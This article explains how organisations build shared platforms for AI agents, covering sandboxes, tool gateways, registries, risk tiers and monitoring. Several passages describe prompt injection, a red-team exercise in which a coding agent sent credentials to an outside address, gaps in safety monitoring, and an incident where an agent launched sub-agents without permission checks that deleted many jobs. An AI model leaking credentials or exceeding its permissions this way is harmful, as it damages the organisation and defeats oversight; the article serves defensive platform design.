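# Shared platforms for building, testing and deploying AI agents across teams

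## What a shared agent platform does

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a document search, a payment system or a command line, and reading the results. An ordinary program called the harness gives the model its instructions, passes on its tool calls and determines when the run ends. A shared agent platform is a set of services that several teams in one organisation use to build, test and run their agents. A platform team builds and operates the services, while each product team builds its own agents on them and is responsible for what those agents do.

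Definitions of an agent vary. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports the definition used by a global bank: a system that works out and carries out a sequence of actions on its own, calling other systems and changing their state as it does so. Most of the risk comes from these changes. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which has no effect until someone acts on it, an agent's wrong action changes records directly. Taken literally, the bank's definition excludes agents that only read data, though they need most of the same services.

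Most agents used in business have had less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. Ali and colleagues mostly saw workflows, in which developers fix the order of the steps and the model carries out some of them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of practitioners, found that 68% of deployed systems took at most ten steps before a human intervened. These limits have probably loosened since 2025.

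From here on, we use the invented example of an organisation whose 12 product teams run a total of 40 agents. Three of these agents recur: a search agent that answers staff questions from internal documents, a coding agent that writes and runs code, and a refund agent that pays money back to customers.

### One run, from request to result

A developer asks the coding agent to repair a failing test in the billing software. The run then goes like this.

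| Step | What happens | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer describes the failing test. | Confirms who the developer is, finds the agent's current version and opens a trace, the ordered record of the run. |
| Start | The harness loads the agent's instructions and its list of tools. | Prepares a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent's code can reach, and sets limits on time and cost. |
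| Model call | The harness sends the instructions and the request to the model. | Adds the credentials for the model provider and counts the cost. |
| Tool call | The model replies with a proposed action: run this test. | Checks the proposal against policy at a tool gateway, a service between agents and tools, and passes it on or refuses it. |
| Execution | The test runs in the sandbox and fails with an error message. | Blocks any outbound access (network connections to systems outside the sandbox) that policy does not allow. |
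| Reading | The harness adds the error message to the model's input and calls the model again. | Records the result and checks the limits. |
| Result | After several rounds the model proposes a code change, and the harness ends the run. | Attaches the trace to the change and discards the sandbox. |

A shared agent platform applies most of its control when the model calls a tool. A language model only produces text, and nothing outside it changes until another program acts on that text, so the organisation can still refuse the call at this point. The model receives the refusal as an error message and may then try something else, which is one reason to cap the number of attempts.

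*Platform Teams Enabling AI*, by LinkedIn engineers Ramgopal and Valluri, describes a similar run. The developer submits a structured request that lists the steps, the permitted tools and what counts as done. An orchestrator then starts a sandbox with its own identity and permissions. Every tool call is checked for permission and logged, and the reviewer receives the proposed code change with the whole trace attached. Inside the sandbox, the agent can edit files, run builds and push its work to a branch for review, but it cannot merge the change, deploy it or browse the internet freely. To upgrade a software library across many code repositories, the orchestrator creates one sandbox per repository and repeats the procedure in each.

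Where the harness runs also matters. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from the maker of the Claude models, begins with a design that put the harness, the sandbox and the session log into a single container, a packaged environment for running software. When the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers couldn't tell from outside whether the cause of a problem was a harness bug, a lost network packet or a dead container, and looking inside would often have exposed user data to them. Code written by the model also ran in the same container as the credentials.

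Anthropic then separated the three. If a sandbox dies, the model now receives a tool-call error, and if the harness dies, a replacement can read the log and resume from the last event. Credentials stay outside the sandbox, and for custom tools a proxy fetches them from a vault when a call needs them. The median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer waited for a container they might never use. Anthropic sells this service and the figures are its own, but the engineering reasons for the change would apply to any platform.

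The other two agents in the invented organisation follow the same path, but different parts of it matter most. The search agent runs no code, so its sandbox does little, but it must never show an employee a document that the employee has no right to read. For the refund agent, the gateway has to check that the order exists, that it belongs to this customer and that the amount is within the limit. If the harness crashes after sending a refund but before recording the reply, its replacement must check the payment system to see whether the refund went through before trying again, or the customer may be refunded twice.

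### The six components

The services in the table fall into six groups.

- Sandboxing supplies the isolated environments in which agents run code, and controls their files, computing resources and outbound access.
- Orchestration starts runs, keeps their state, retries failed steps and stops runs that exceed their limits.
- Observability collects the traces, with their model calls, tool calls, results, costs and approvals, and lets people search them.
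- Access control gives each agent an identity and decides which tools and data it may use, and on whose behalf.
- Evaluation runs an agent on a set of tasks with stated scoring rules, so that a team can repeat the test after every change.
- Lifecycle management follows each agent from first draft to retirement. Its centre is the registry, a list of all agents with their owners, versions, permissions, evaluation results and risk tiers (classes of agents that could do similar harm and so must meet the same requirements).

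Actual products divide the work differently. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes Amazon's AgentCore as four services: runtime, evaluations, registry and observability. Kagenti, an open-source agent platform, has more than a dozen workstreams, including separate ones for sandboxing, identity, benchmarking and a gateway for tools.

The connections between a platform's components matter more than the number of components. MLflow's *Your Agents Need an AI Platform* illustrates this with a hypothetical support agent that tells a customer a refund has gone through when it hasn't. The trace shows that the order lookup returned an error and the model ignored it. The team would then want to add the case to its evaluation and find out whether a recent change to the instructions caused the fault. If one tool holds the traces, another the test results and a third the versions of the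 instructions, somebody has to build and maintain the links between them. MLflow's maintainers are promoting their own product, but the point about links applies to any product a team picks, and to home-made tools.

### Setting the rules and doing the work

Engineers divide a platform's services into a control plane, which manages configuration and resources, and a data plane, which executes requests. For agents, the control plane holds the registry, access policies and approved settings. The data plane runs the harnesses and sandboxes and makes the model calls. The tool gateway belongs partly to each, since it applies rules from the control plane to live calls.

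*Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, built with Finnish companies, that keeps identity, approvals and audit records in one layer and runs AI workloads in another, so that a heavy job cannot hold up approvals. The prototype only simulated hardware allocation, so it tests the approval procedure rather than enforcement on real machines. *Agyn* (2026) presents an open-source agent platform and recommends keeping an agent's prompt, tools, secrets and resource limits in versioned files that colleagues can review and roll back, as with any other infrastructure. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, the registry is the control plane, and an agent moves from draft to approved, published, deprecated and retired.

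Because the control plane is separate, running agents can sometimes continue with their last known configuration when it is down, but permissions go out of date faster than settings do. If a gateway cannot check whether the refund agent is still allowed to pay, it must either refuse the refund or rely on an earlier check, and teams should decide in advance which it will do.

How fast a new rule takes effect depends on where the check runs. AI Engineer's *AI platform engineering*, a reference text that draws on conference talks and technical documents, distinguishes a template, a library and an operated endpoint. Suppose the invented organisation decides on Tuesday to lower the amount the refund agent may pay without a person's approval from £200 to £50, starting on Friday. If the limit is in a project template that teams copy, the change affects only agents created later. If it is in a shared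 library, the refund agent gets the new limit when the product team next deploys. If the tool gateway enforces it, the platform team changes one setting and can test it before Friday. This works only if every refund call passes through the gateway, because even one forgotten direct connection to the payment system would bypass the limit.

### What earlier platforms supplied, and what is new

Much of what a shared agent platform does existed before agents. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) white paper on platforms, announced by Gavant and Bangser (2023), explains why companies built internal developer platforms. They had given software teams a great deal of autonomy and liked the results, but wanted to reduce the cost, security risk and inefficiency that came with it. The platforms gave teams a common set of tools, templates and documentation. Agent platforms provide most of the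 same things, including self-service deployment.

Shared agent platforms take model registries and pre-release tests from machine-learning operations, the practice of preparing data, validating models and keeping their predictions running. AI Engineer recounts that Uber's engineers commonly built a separate container for each project's predictions until the company began a shared system, Michelangelo, in 2015. By 2017 dozens of teams used it. Machine-learning operations also showed the value of testing the whole system along with the model. In an experiment at Google Play, a 2% rise in the homepage's app-install rate was attributed to correcting one mismatch between the training data and the live data.

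Shared agent platforms may also inherit drawbacks from internal developer platforms. AI Engineer cites the 2024 survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, which associated internal developer platforms with higher individual productivity but also with slower, less stable delivery. Extra handoffs between teams may explain this, but the survey cannot establish the cause.

Agents need new controls because they choose their own actions. In conventional refund software, a programmer writes the conditions for issuing a refund, and a reviewer can read them before release. The refund agent's model chooses its sequence of actions during the run, based on its instructions and the text it receives from the customer and the tools. Reviewers therefore cannot check every path before release, so the platform has to check permissions on each call. Hostile text in a customer's message or a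 retrieved document can also redirect the model, an attack called prompt injection, so the platform has to treat what the agent reads as a possible source of commands.

A new model can make parts of the harness unnecessary. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so the company added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't finish early in this way, and the resets were no longer needed. A newer model can also break a working agent, and Pan and colleagues interviewed teams that kept old models running for this reason.

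### When each team builds its own

If twelve teams each built six components, they would have 72 components to build and maintain. In practice they would build fewer, because a team under deadline writes the harness, which it needs to run anything, and puts off the evaluation and the records.

According to ByteByteGo's *The Evolution of LinkedIn's Generative AI Tech Stack*, each product team at LinkedIn first built its own scaffolding for prompts, model calls and memory. Ramgopal and Valluri call this pattern a trap. *AGL-1* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI governance in large companies, also argues for sharing access control, tool authorisation and audit evidence, which every application must otherwise handle alone. AI Engineer, however, leaves open when shared maintenance reduces total effort, because set-up gets easier immediately while support and migration work builds up over many releases.

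The case for shared testing has better evidence. Many teams have no repeatable results, since Pan and colleagues found that 75% used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or live comparisons. When teams do produce scores, small differences in set-up distort them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared runs of the same model, harness and tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, changing only the sandboxes' computing resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than under the strictest limits. Scores also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analysed 60,000 agent runs on software-repair tasks and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run chosen.

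If two teams test rival coding agents in their own sandboxes and get scores of 71% and 75%, the gap could come from different amounts of sandbox memory, from chance, or from one agent being better. A shared test environment removes the difference in memory, but the teams still have to repeat the runs to account for chance.

A shared platform also keeps a registry of agents. If a model provider announces that it will withdraw a model in 60 days, the platform team can use an up-to-date registry to look up which of the 40 agents use that model and who owns them. Without one, someone has to write to 12 teams and wait for replies, and an agent that runs once a month may be discovered only when it fails.

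A platform can also share too much. Agents at the software company Salesforce once shared a single planner, the component that determines what an agent does next. Saraf recalls in *Creating a Multi-Tenant AI Agent Platform Handling 7K+ Sessions Without Cross-Team Interference* that a fault in one agent could break others, a burst of traffic to one left the rest short of computing power, and every deployment needed coordination because more than 100 engineers were contributing. The replacement platform provides sessions, stored state, tool access and tracing, while each team writes and deploys its own reasoning logic. For example, an agent that answers questions from company data uses the same session store as one that changes customers' data configurations after asking for confirmation, though the two have almost no logic in common.

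## Deciding what to share and what each agent must meet

Salesforce's engineers learned which parts of their platform to share only after a shared planner had caused problems. An organisation starting now can first list its agents, name an owner for each and sort them into risk tiers. It should do this before deciding which services to require of every team, which to make optional and which to leave to the product teams, because a platform team can't set requirements for an agent it doesn't know exists.

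### Listing the agents and naming owners

Asking the teams is the obvious way to start, but it will miss some agents because people forget the script that a former colleague left running, or don't think of it as an agent. Many of the missing agents can be found through model providers' invoices and access keys, lists of scheduled jobs, and service accounts, which are logins that belong to programs. In the invented organisation, the 12 teams report 31 agents. The access keys lead to six more and the service accounts in the payment and customer systems to another three, for a total of 40.

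Teams will disagree about what counts as an agent. A fixed workflow in which the model fills in a single step belongs on the list if that step changes a customer's record. Two copies of the refund agent with different payment limits need separate entries because they can do different amounts of damage.

The first version of the registry needs little more than what someone would ask in an emergency: what the agent is for, which model and tools it uses, what data it can read, when it last ran and how its requests reach the model. Teams easily leave out that last item. If the refund agent calls the model through the platform during the day but its nightly batch still uses an old direct connection, the platform's checks cover only the daytime traffic.

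The owner should be a named person in the product team who can switch the agent off and who answers for what it does. A shared mailbox isn't enough, because nobody in particular has to act on a message sent there. The platform team shouldn't adopt unclaimed agents either, because it can keep the refund agent running but can't judge whether a refund was right. It can instead remove an unclaimed agent's permission to change anything, announce a shutdown date and wait. The wait has to be longer than the agent's cycle, since nobody will miss a month-end report during two weeks' notice in the middle of the month. After this first count, the registry stays accurate only if every release and retirement updates it.

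### Four questions and three tiers

Four questions are enough for an initial sorting of agents: what data the agent reads, what it can change, whether the change can be undone, and whether it is exposed to untrusted content or the open internet. The answers should be based on the agent's permissions, not its instructions. An agent that is told never to delete files but has permission to do so counts as able to delete them.

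One workable rule sorts the answers like this:

- Tier 1 agents read only public material or material open to all staff, change nothing outside their sandbox and meet no untrusted content.
- Tier 3 agents can make a change that the organisation can't reliably undo, or they combine confidential data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.
- Tier 2 holds everything in between.

| Question | Search agent | Coding agent | Refund agent |
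|---|---|---|---|
| What data does it read? | Internal documents, some of them confidential | Source code | Customer and payment records |
| What can it change? | Nothing | Files in its sandbox, and a branch that awaits review | Customers' balances and the company's money |
| Can the change be undone? | There is no change to undo | Yes, by deleting the branch | Not reliably |
| Does it meet untrusted content or the open internet? | Yes, in documents from suppliers | Yes, in software packages from outside | Yes, in customers' messages |
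| Tier | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The search agent only narrowly qualifies for Tier 2. It reads confidential documents alongside text written by outsiders, but it has no outbound access and its answers go only to the employee who asked. If its team lets it send email, it moves to Tier 3, because prompt injection through a supplier's document could then leak confidential text. The coding agent stays in Tier 2 as long as it gets its packages from an approved internal copy and a person merges its work. Teams also have a reason to give up access they don't need, since a search agent restricted to the staff handbook would be in Tier 1.

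Whether a change can be undone is the hardest question to answer honestly. A database administrator can restore a customer's address from a backup, but if nobody notices the error for three weeks, letters will already have gone to the wrong house. Teams should therefore count a change as reversible only if someone would probably notice and reverse it before it did much harm.

A rule under which one irreversible power is enough for Tier 3 works better than adding up points, because two agents can get the same total when only one of them could do permanent damage. If each answer were scored from 0 to 2, the coding agent would get 4: one point for reading source code, one for changing a branch, none for reversibility and two for outside content. An agent that deletes expired backups would also get 4, with two points for what it changes and two because nobody can bring a deleted backup back.

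The tiers determine the minimum requirements for each agent. In the table, a pre-approved configuration is a combination of sandbox, tools and permissions that reviewers have checked once and teams may reuse without a new review. In a central review, a group outside the product team assesses the agent, using the same criteria for every team.

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2, in addition | Tier 3, in addition |
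|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Registry entry with a named owner | A deputy who can also stop the agent | The owner confirms the permissions every quarter |
| Access | Model calls go through the platform; no outbound access | The gateway checks every tool call; outbound access only to listed destinations | Limits on the size and number of actions; a person approves anything above them |
| Records | A trace of every run | The trace identifies the person for whom the agent acted | A record before and after each irreversible action |
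| Evaluation | A small set of typical tasks | Hostile text and forbidden requests | Tools that fail halfway, such as a refund with no confirmation |
| Release | Pre-approved configuration | Review of anything that differs from a pre-approved configuration | Central review, then a small group of users first |

Tier 3 needs a limit on the number of actions as well as on their size. If the refund agent had only a £50 limit per refund, it could issue 500 wrong refunds of £49, costing £24,500, without anyone's approval.

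One small platform team cannot bring 40 agents up to the minimum at once. If seven of them fall into Tier 3, the team can start with those seven and let the others run as they are for a few months, provided they gain no new permissions during that time.

### Which services every team must use

One useful test of whether a service should be compulsory is whether other teams suffer when one team does without it. A team that skips the project template loses its own time, but if it skips the trace, nobody can reconstruct what its agent did to another team's records. By this test, the registry, agent identities, traces and the route to the model providers should be compulsory for everyone. The tool gateway should be compulsory for every agent that can change or read anything sensitive, and the sandbox for every agent that runs code. The evaluation framework, orchestration and templates can be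 optional, as long as teams using their own tools still meet their tier's requirements and record the results in the registry. Instructions, reasoning logic and the test cases for a particular task stay with the product team because it knows the task.

The compulsory list should be short, because teams may have to wait for each item on it and any item can fail for all of them at once.

Product teams will ask for much more than this. Waseem and colleagues, who built the Finnish sandbox prototype, collected such requests by interviewing senior technical staff at three companies, Bittium, Q4US and Solita. Each interview began with a walkthrough of the current prototype, and the interviewee then said what was missing, what security they expected and what they would change. The researchers transcribed the recordings, grouped the requests by theme and sent them back to the interviewees for confirmation.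 Every two weeks they showed the prototype to DIMECC, which coordinated the project. A platform team could copy this procedure with little effort, because people find it easier to criticise a screen in front of them than to list requirements for a platform they have never seen.

*AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the longer report on the same project, records what each company stressed. Bittium, which makes secure communications systems, wanted strict isolation between the organisations on the platform. Q4US, a small software firm, asked for cost estimates, benchmarking templates and help with automated testing. Solita cared about anonymisation and national data laws. The project's catalogue eventually reached 41 AI services. Asking who would suffer if a service were missing would quickly narrow down which ones to require. Isolation and data rules protect everyone and should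 be compulsory, while a cost estimator can be left to those who want it.

Besides its control plane and the layer that runs AI workloads, the prototype has three layers: a web interface for users, a gateway that passes approved requests from the control plane to the AI services, and a storage layer for records. The interface hides options a user isn't allowed to use, but the control plane checks each request again, so the protection doesn't depend on the interface. The control plane also holds the credentials for outside model providers.

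A new user registers, confirms an email address and selects an organisation and a role. The companies wanted low-risk roles to be approved automatically and sensitive ones to be reviewed manually, with the option to escalate. Like the scheme above for agents, this saves reviewers' time for the cases that need it. Requests for computing hardware go through a similar approval process and are subject to quotas.

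Some of the project's lessons apply to agent platforms. The researchers put their access checks into shared code that runs before the rest of a request, and concluded that this works only if developers apply it at every entry point. They also found that the development and deployed versions kept different logs. One wrote structured audit records, while the other only printed messages to a console, so a team that tested its audit trail in the first could have wrongly assumed that it would work in the second. The database they had chosen for simplicity struggled when several users wrote to it at once. When the partners judged whether the sandbox was ready, they seemed to care more about traceable approvals than about advanced AI features.

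The evidence for the platform itself is thin. The researchers tried forbidden actions by hand across roles and organisations, and the checks blocked them, but they had no comprehensive automated tests. They did not measure how much work adoption took or how much delay the approvals added. The project involved three companies in one Finnish partnership, so it is better evidence for its method of gathering requirements than for the claim that others would want the same platform.

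### What to build in common, and how teams come to accept it

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, published an Engineering Playbook in June 2026 describing its own infrastructure. AISI said it released the playbook because every team attempting serious evaluation was building much the same things from scratch: somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to model providers, and the computing power to host models.

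The Playbook has five layers. Evaluate is the framework for repeatable tests, and Isolate provides environments for running them, with containment that matches the risk of the work. Connect sits between researchers and model providers and gives the organisation an audit record and control over costs. Run gives researchers a working platform with a machine, data and a way to deploy applications, and Scale supplies enough computing power for the largest open-weight models. Teams can adopt one layer without the rest. AISI designed the layers for people who test models, so an organisation whose agents pay refunds would have to add a registry and permissions for its business systems. But Isolate and Connect correspond closely to two items on the compulsory list above, the sandbox and the common route to model providers.

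AISI's evaluation toolkit, Inspect, was already public by then. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, had built its own lightweight framework and run tens of thousands of samples on it, but gave it up for Inspect. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, published in November 2024, the organisation sets out the arguments for and against the switch.

Apollo considered switching to a general tool because it wanted to stop duplicating others' work and had found it painful to convert its evaluations into its partners' formats. But switching would mean losing control over design decisions, and Apollo's own framework put more weight on type safety, meaning automatic checks on the kinds of data that pass between parts of a program. A general tool would also be more complex than Apollo needed, and new features might take longer to arrive. Moving the existing evaluations could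 take weeks and introduce bugs.

Apollo then built and ran evaluations on Inspect for three months and hit various problems, none of which it judged fundamental. The maintainers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and they added many features the morning after Apollo requested them. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain features, including secure agent sandboxes, that Apollo would have needed months to build alone. AISI's later account cites the sandboxes as a reason for the switch but doesn't mention that Apollo was still waiting for them. This omission matters to teams following Apollo's example, because Apollo based its decision partly on features it expected the maintainers to deliver.

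Apollo wrote its post when it made the switch, so the post can't show whether the effort was worthwhile. It does suggest that a platform team could win over a sceptical product team by letting it try the service on real work for a few months and answering its questions quickly. Apollo could also have rejected the service, which gave the maintainers a reason to listen. Teams can't leave a compulsory service, so the platform team should publish its response times and let someone outside the team hold it to them.

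Teams can also adopt only part of a shared platform. METR, another organisation that evaluates advanced models, runs Inspect underneath its own open-source cloud platform, according to AISI.

### When a compulsory control misses some of the traffic

A control can be compulsory and still not run everywhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a large gap in the coverage of the company's blocking classifiers, programs that check a model's traffic and stop anything that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About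 50,000 people had access during those eleven months, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and stopped the system from logging what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no alerts from these platforms, just as they would have if there had been no problems.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most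 of the conversations were short.

That is the company's judgement of its own failure, and it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), doesn't settle whether that judgement is right, because it covers a different part of the report and is based only on Anthropic's own text.

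The inventory was incomplete before the setting did any harm. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as The Next Web quotes the company. Nobody was likely to check the classifiers on a route missing from the inventory. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and now thinks similar gaps elsewhere are more likely. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that such gaps are the right thing to worry about and adds that these mistakes often last a long time and spread widely before anyone finds them.

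Monitoring can also cover only a small share of traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the same document, lists how much internal traffic Anthropic's monitors examined. One monitor covered all output with extended reasoning from common agent harnesses, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools was examined. A monitor that picks requests at random at that rate has about an 18% chance of picking at least one of 100 harmful requests, and it would take about 1,150 harmful requests to raise that chance to 90%. Sampling at this rate can show that a bad habit is common, but it will usually miss a single destructive act.

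The same blog describes an incident in which Anthropic neither logged nor monitored an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because no record exists.

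Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents and is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The controls are probably the more durable measure because they don't rely on each employee choosing the right configuration.

A platform team can look for such gaps by comparing its traces with an independent count, such as the model provider's bill. Suppose the provider bills the invented organisation for 1,000,000 calls in September, and the traces contain 940,000. The other 60,000 calls bypassed the platform or lost their records, and a breakdown of the bill by access key should show which agents made them. The refund agent's nightly batch might account for most of them.

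This comparison wouldn't have caught Anthropic's problem if the platforms' ordinary transcripts were complete, because the check itself was missing. To find a missing check, the platform team can test every route weekly with a harmless request that the control should refuse. A route fails if the request gets through, or if the control refuses it but logs nothing. This test would probably have exposed the gap on the feedback platforms within days, provided somebody had included them in the list of routes.

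Teams will still need exemptions, for safety testing among other things. Each exemption should switch off only one control, leave logging on, and have an owner and an end date. For example, the refund agent's team could test it under heavy load with a two-day exemption from the limit on the number of refunds, using a copy of the payment system that holds no real money. The platform would keep recording traces, and the limit would return after two days unless somebody renewed the exemption.

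## Choosing and checking a sandbox

Every agent that runs code has to use the platform's sandbox, so the platform team must decide how strongly the sandbox isolates that code and check that the isolation is in place when a run starts. The team must decide separately which network addresses the code can reach, because code in even a strongly isolated virtual machine can send a customer list to any address the network allows.

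Training a model to refuse bad requests doesn't remove the need for these limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a malicious prompt. Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user and looked like ordinary work, so Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outbound access would have prevented this.

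### What the agent's code shares with the host

A sandbox runs on a host machine, and the kernel is the core of that machine's operating system. Code that takes over the kernel controls every program on the machine, including other teams' sandboxes. The isolation options differ mainly in how directly they let the agent's code interact with that kernel.

| Option | What the agent's code shares with the host | Main costs | Suitable uses |
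|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system permissions | The kernel, the installed programs and any files the rules leave readable | Almost no delay, but the rules need care | A developer's own agent on the developer's own machine |
| Container | The kernel | Loading the container's files | Code that someone has reviewed |
| Container with a user-space kernel | The machine, but no direct use of its kernel | Some programs run slower or fail | Most code written by a model |
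| Micro virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine into virtual ones | Fixed memory and processors, and more programs that fail | Code from strangers, or several teams on one machine |
| Full virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | Starting and maintaining a whole operating system | High-risk tests, and tasks that need a complete computer |

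Claude Code is an example of sandboxing with operating-system permissions. At first it asked the user to approve every write, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the prompts and became less attentive as they saw more of them. Anthropic then used the sandboxing features of macOS and Linux to let the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but block network access by default. This cut the number of prompts by 84%, and it adds little delay because no machine has to boot. However, a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits, and a tired user can still let a command run without them. An approval prompt alone provides no isolation, as Anthropic's documentation explains for the confirmation that Claude Code requests before deleting important folders.

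A container has its own files and list of running programs, but it passes system calls, such as requests to open a file, to the host's kernel. gVisor, the best-known user-space kernel, is an ordinary program that handles those calls itself, so an attack written for the host's kernel hits gVisor instead. Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service.

A micro virtual machine has its own kernel and little else. Xu Wang, co-founder of the open-source project Kata Containers, argues, as Superuser reports, that nobody can guarantee that code a model has just written is safe, so it needs the same treatment as an unknown customer's program in a public cloud. Some products add another barrier. Firecracker, which runs Amazon's Lambda service, also confines the program that manages each virtual machine in case code breaks out of the virtual machine, according to Agentic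 Software Engineering's *Sandboxing technologies*.

METR's *Isolation Levels* gives the most detailed account of the drawbacks, based on a shared evaluation platform that offers several of these options. On micro virtual machines built with Amazon's Nitro system, web browsers fail unless they start without their own internal sandbox, and a program can't exceed its memory or processor limit even briefly. Kata machines can't use graphics processors, don't run 32-bit programs, and shut down after moving about 8 GiB of data in and out. Because graphics processors are a problem for all the stronger options on the platform, a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container. METR advises compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring and human approvals, or with dedicated machines.

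METR also found that, on half a processor, a Kata machine in its most restricted network mode started about 35 programs a second in sequence, compared with about 410 in its open mode. At those rates, a software build that starts 5,000 small programs in sequence would take almost two and a half minutes to start them in the restricted mode and 12 seconds in the open mode. Both modes use the same virtual machine, but in the restricted mode each program waits until the platform has recorded its start. The difference disappeared when 64 such sequences ran at once. A team that blamed virtualisation for a slow build might therefore give up the protection of the virtual machine when the restricted network mode was causing the delay.

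Comparable start-up times are harder to find. Anthropic ranks its designs from a light native sandbox through a container to a full virtual machine, but gives no times. Northflank, which sells sandbox hosting, puts Kata's start-up at about 200 milliseconds. But METR warns that the first sandbox on a new machine can take a few minutes to start if its image (the packaged files from which a sandbox starts) is large, because the files have to be copied. A platform team will usually save more time by shrinking its images or loading them in advance than by choosing the fastest technology. It should measure the time from a request to the first completed command, both on a machine that already has the image and on one that doesn't.

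Full virtual machines have drawbacks that don't show up in a speed test. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer because its users can't be expected to judge technical commands. Only the folder the user selects is visible inside the virtual machine. In the first version, the harness also ran there, and any failure during startup made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the harness out. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve its event logs afterwards, but this is slower than live monitoring.

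Anthropic found the established components, including gVisor and the hypervisors, dependable across all three products. The failure was in a network proxy the company had written itself. A platform team should spend most of its review time on the code it writes to connect its sandbox to everything else.

### AISI's toolkit

AISI publishes the sandboxes it uses for its own evaluations. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, existing products were too narrow for testing agents. Some ran Python code securely, for example, but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. The toolkit adds three plugins to Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework:

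- The Docker Compose plugin runs a group of containers and is the easiest to start with.
- The Kubernetes plugin runs more complex environments on a cluster of machines, and starts or stops containers as demand changes.
- The Proxmox plugin runs full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists more plugins, including some that rent sandboxes from the cloud providers Amazon, Modal and Daytona. A platform team can therefore change an evaluation's sandbox without replacing the evaluation framework.

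In every case Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. This keeps the test's controls away from the code under test, and it resembles the separation of harness and sandbox that Anthropic adopted for its managed agents. AISI expects that an agent might one day use the results it sends back to attack Inspect, so the harness should treat whatever the sandbox returns as untrusted data.

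Inspect also has a "local" option, which runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation itself, though it is easily mistaken for a light sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxes* reserves it for evaluations that are already inside another sandbox. METR's platform rejects it because the agent's commands would have access to the harness's files and credentials.

The toolkit's protocol helps a team decide how much isolation an evaluation needs in three separate areas. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host machine or damaging it. Network isolation controls which external systems the model can reach.

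Choosing host isolation and network access separately avoids adding protection where it isn't needed. A virtual machine would add little for the search agent, which runs no code, but its network access matters a great deal. An agent that tests whether a suspicious program is harmful needs the strongest host isolation and no network. An agent that compares public web pages needs wide network access, but an ordinary container may be enough if the agent has nothing confidential and can't run code.

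AISI leaves the final choice of sandbox to the senior person responsible for each evaluation and the technical lead. This suits an institute whose evaluations sometimes test whether a model can escape. A company with 40 agents, many of them alike, would do better to have people in the same roles approve a few configurations in advance and decide case by case only for agents that fit none of them.

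METR's platform has only two sandbox levels, standard and strict. At the standard level, a sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task determines its network access. At the strict level, the code runs without special privileges on gVisor or a Nitro machine, and the person who launches the evaluation sets the network access. One part of an evaluation can raise its own level but can't lower it. If the platform can't provide a control that the strict level requires, the run doesn't start. This last rule is worth copying. An agent works just as well or better in a weaker sandbox, so a silent fallback to one is hard to notice.

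### Outbound access

Denying network access by default is the best starting point. If someone forgets a necessary permission, the run fails and the team notices, but a forgotten restriction on an open network causes no error. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that a sandbox with no network settings on METR's platform can only look up names within the cluster and reach the other containers in its own run.

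When an agent needs something from outside the sandbox, the team can allow individual destinations. The University of Cambridge advises its developers to look up a blocked request in the log and allow the domain only if the project needs it. This takes more effort than guessing a list beforehand, but there is then a reason for each entry.

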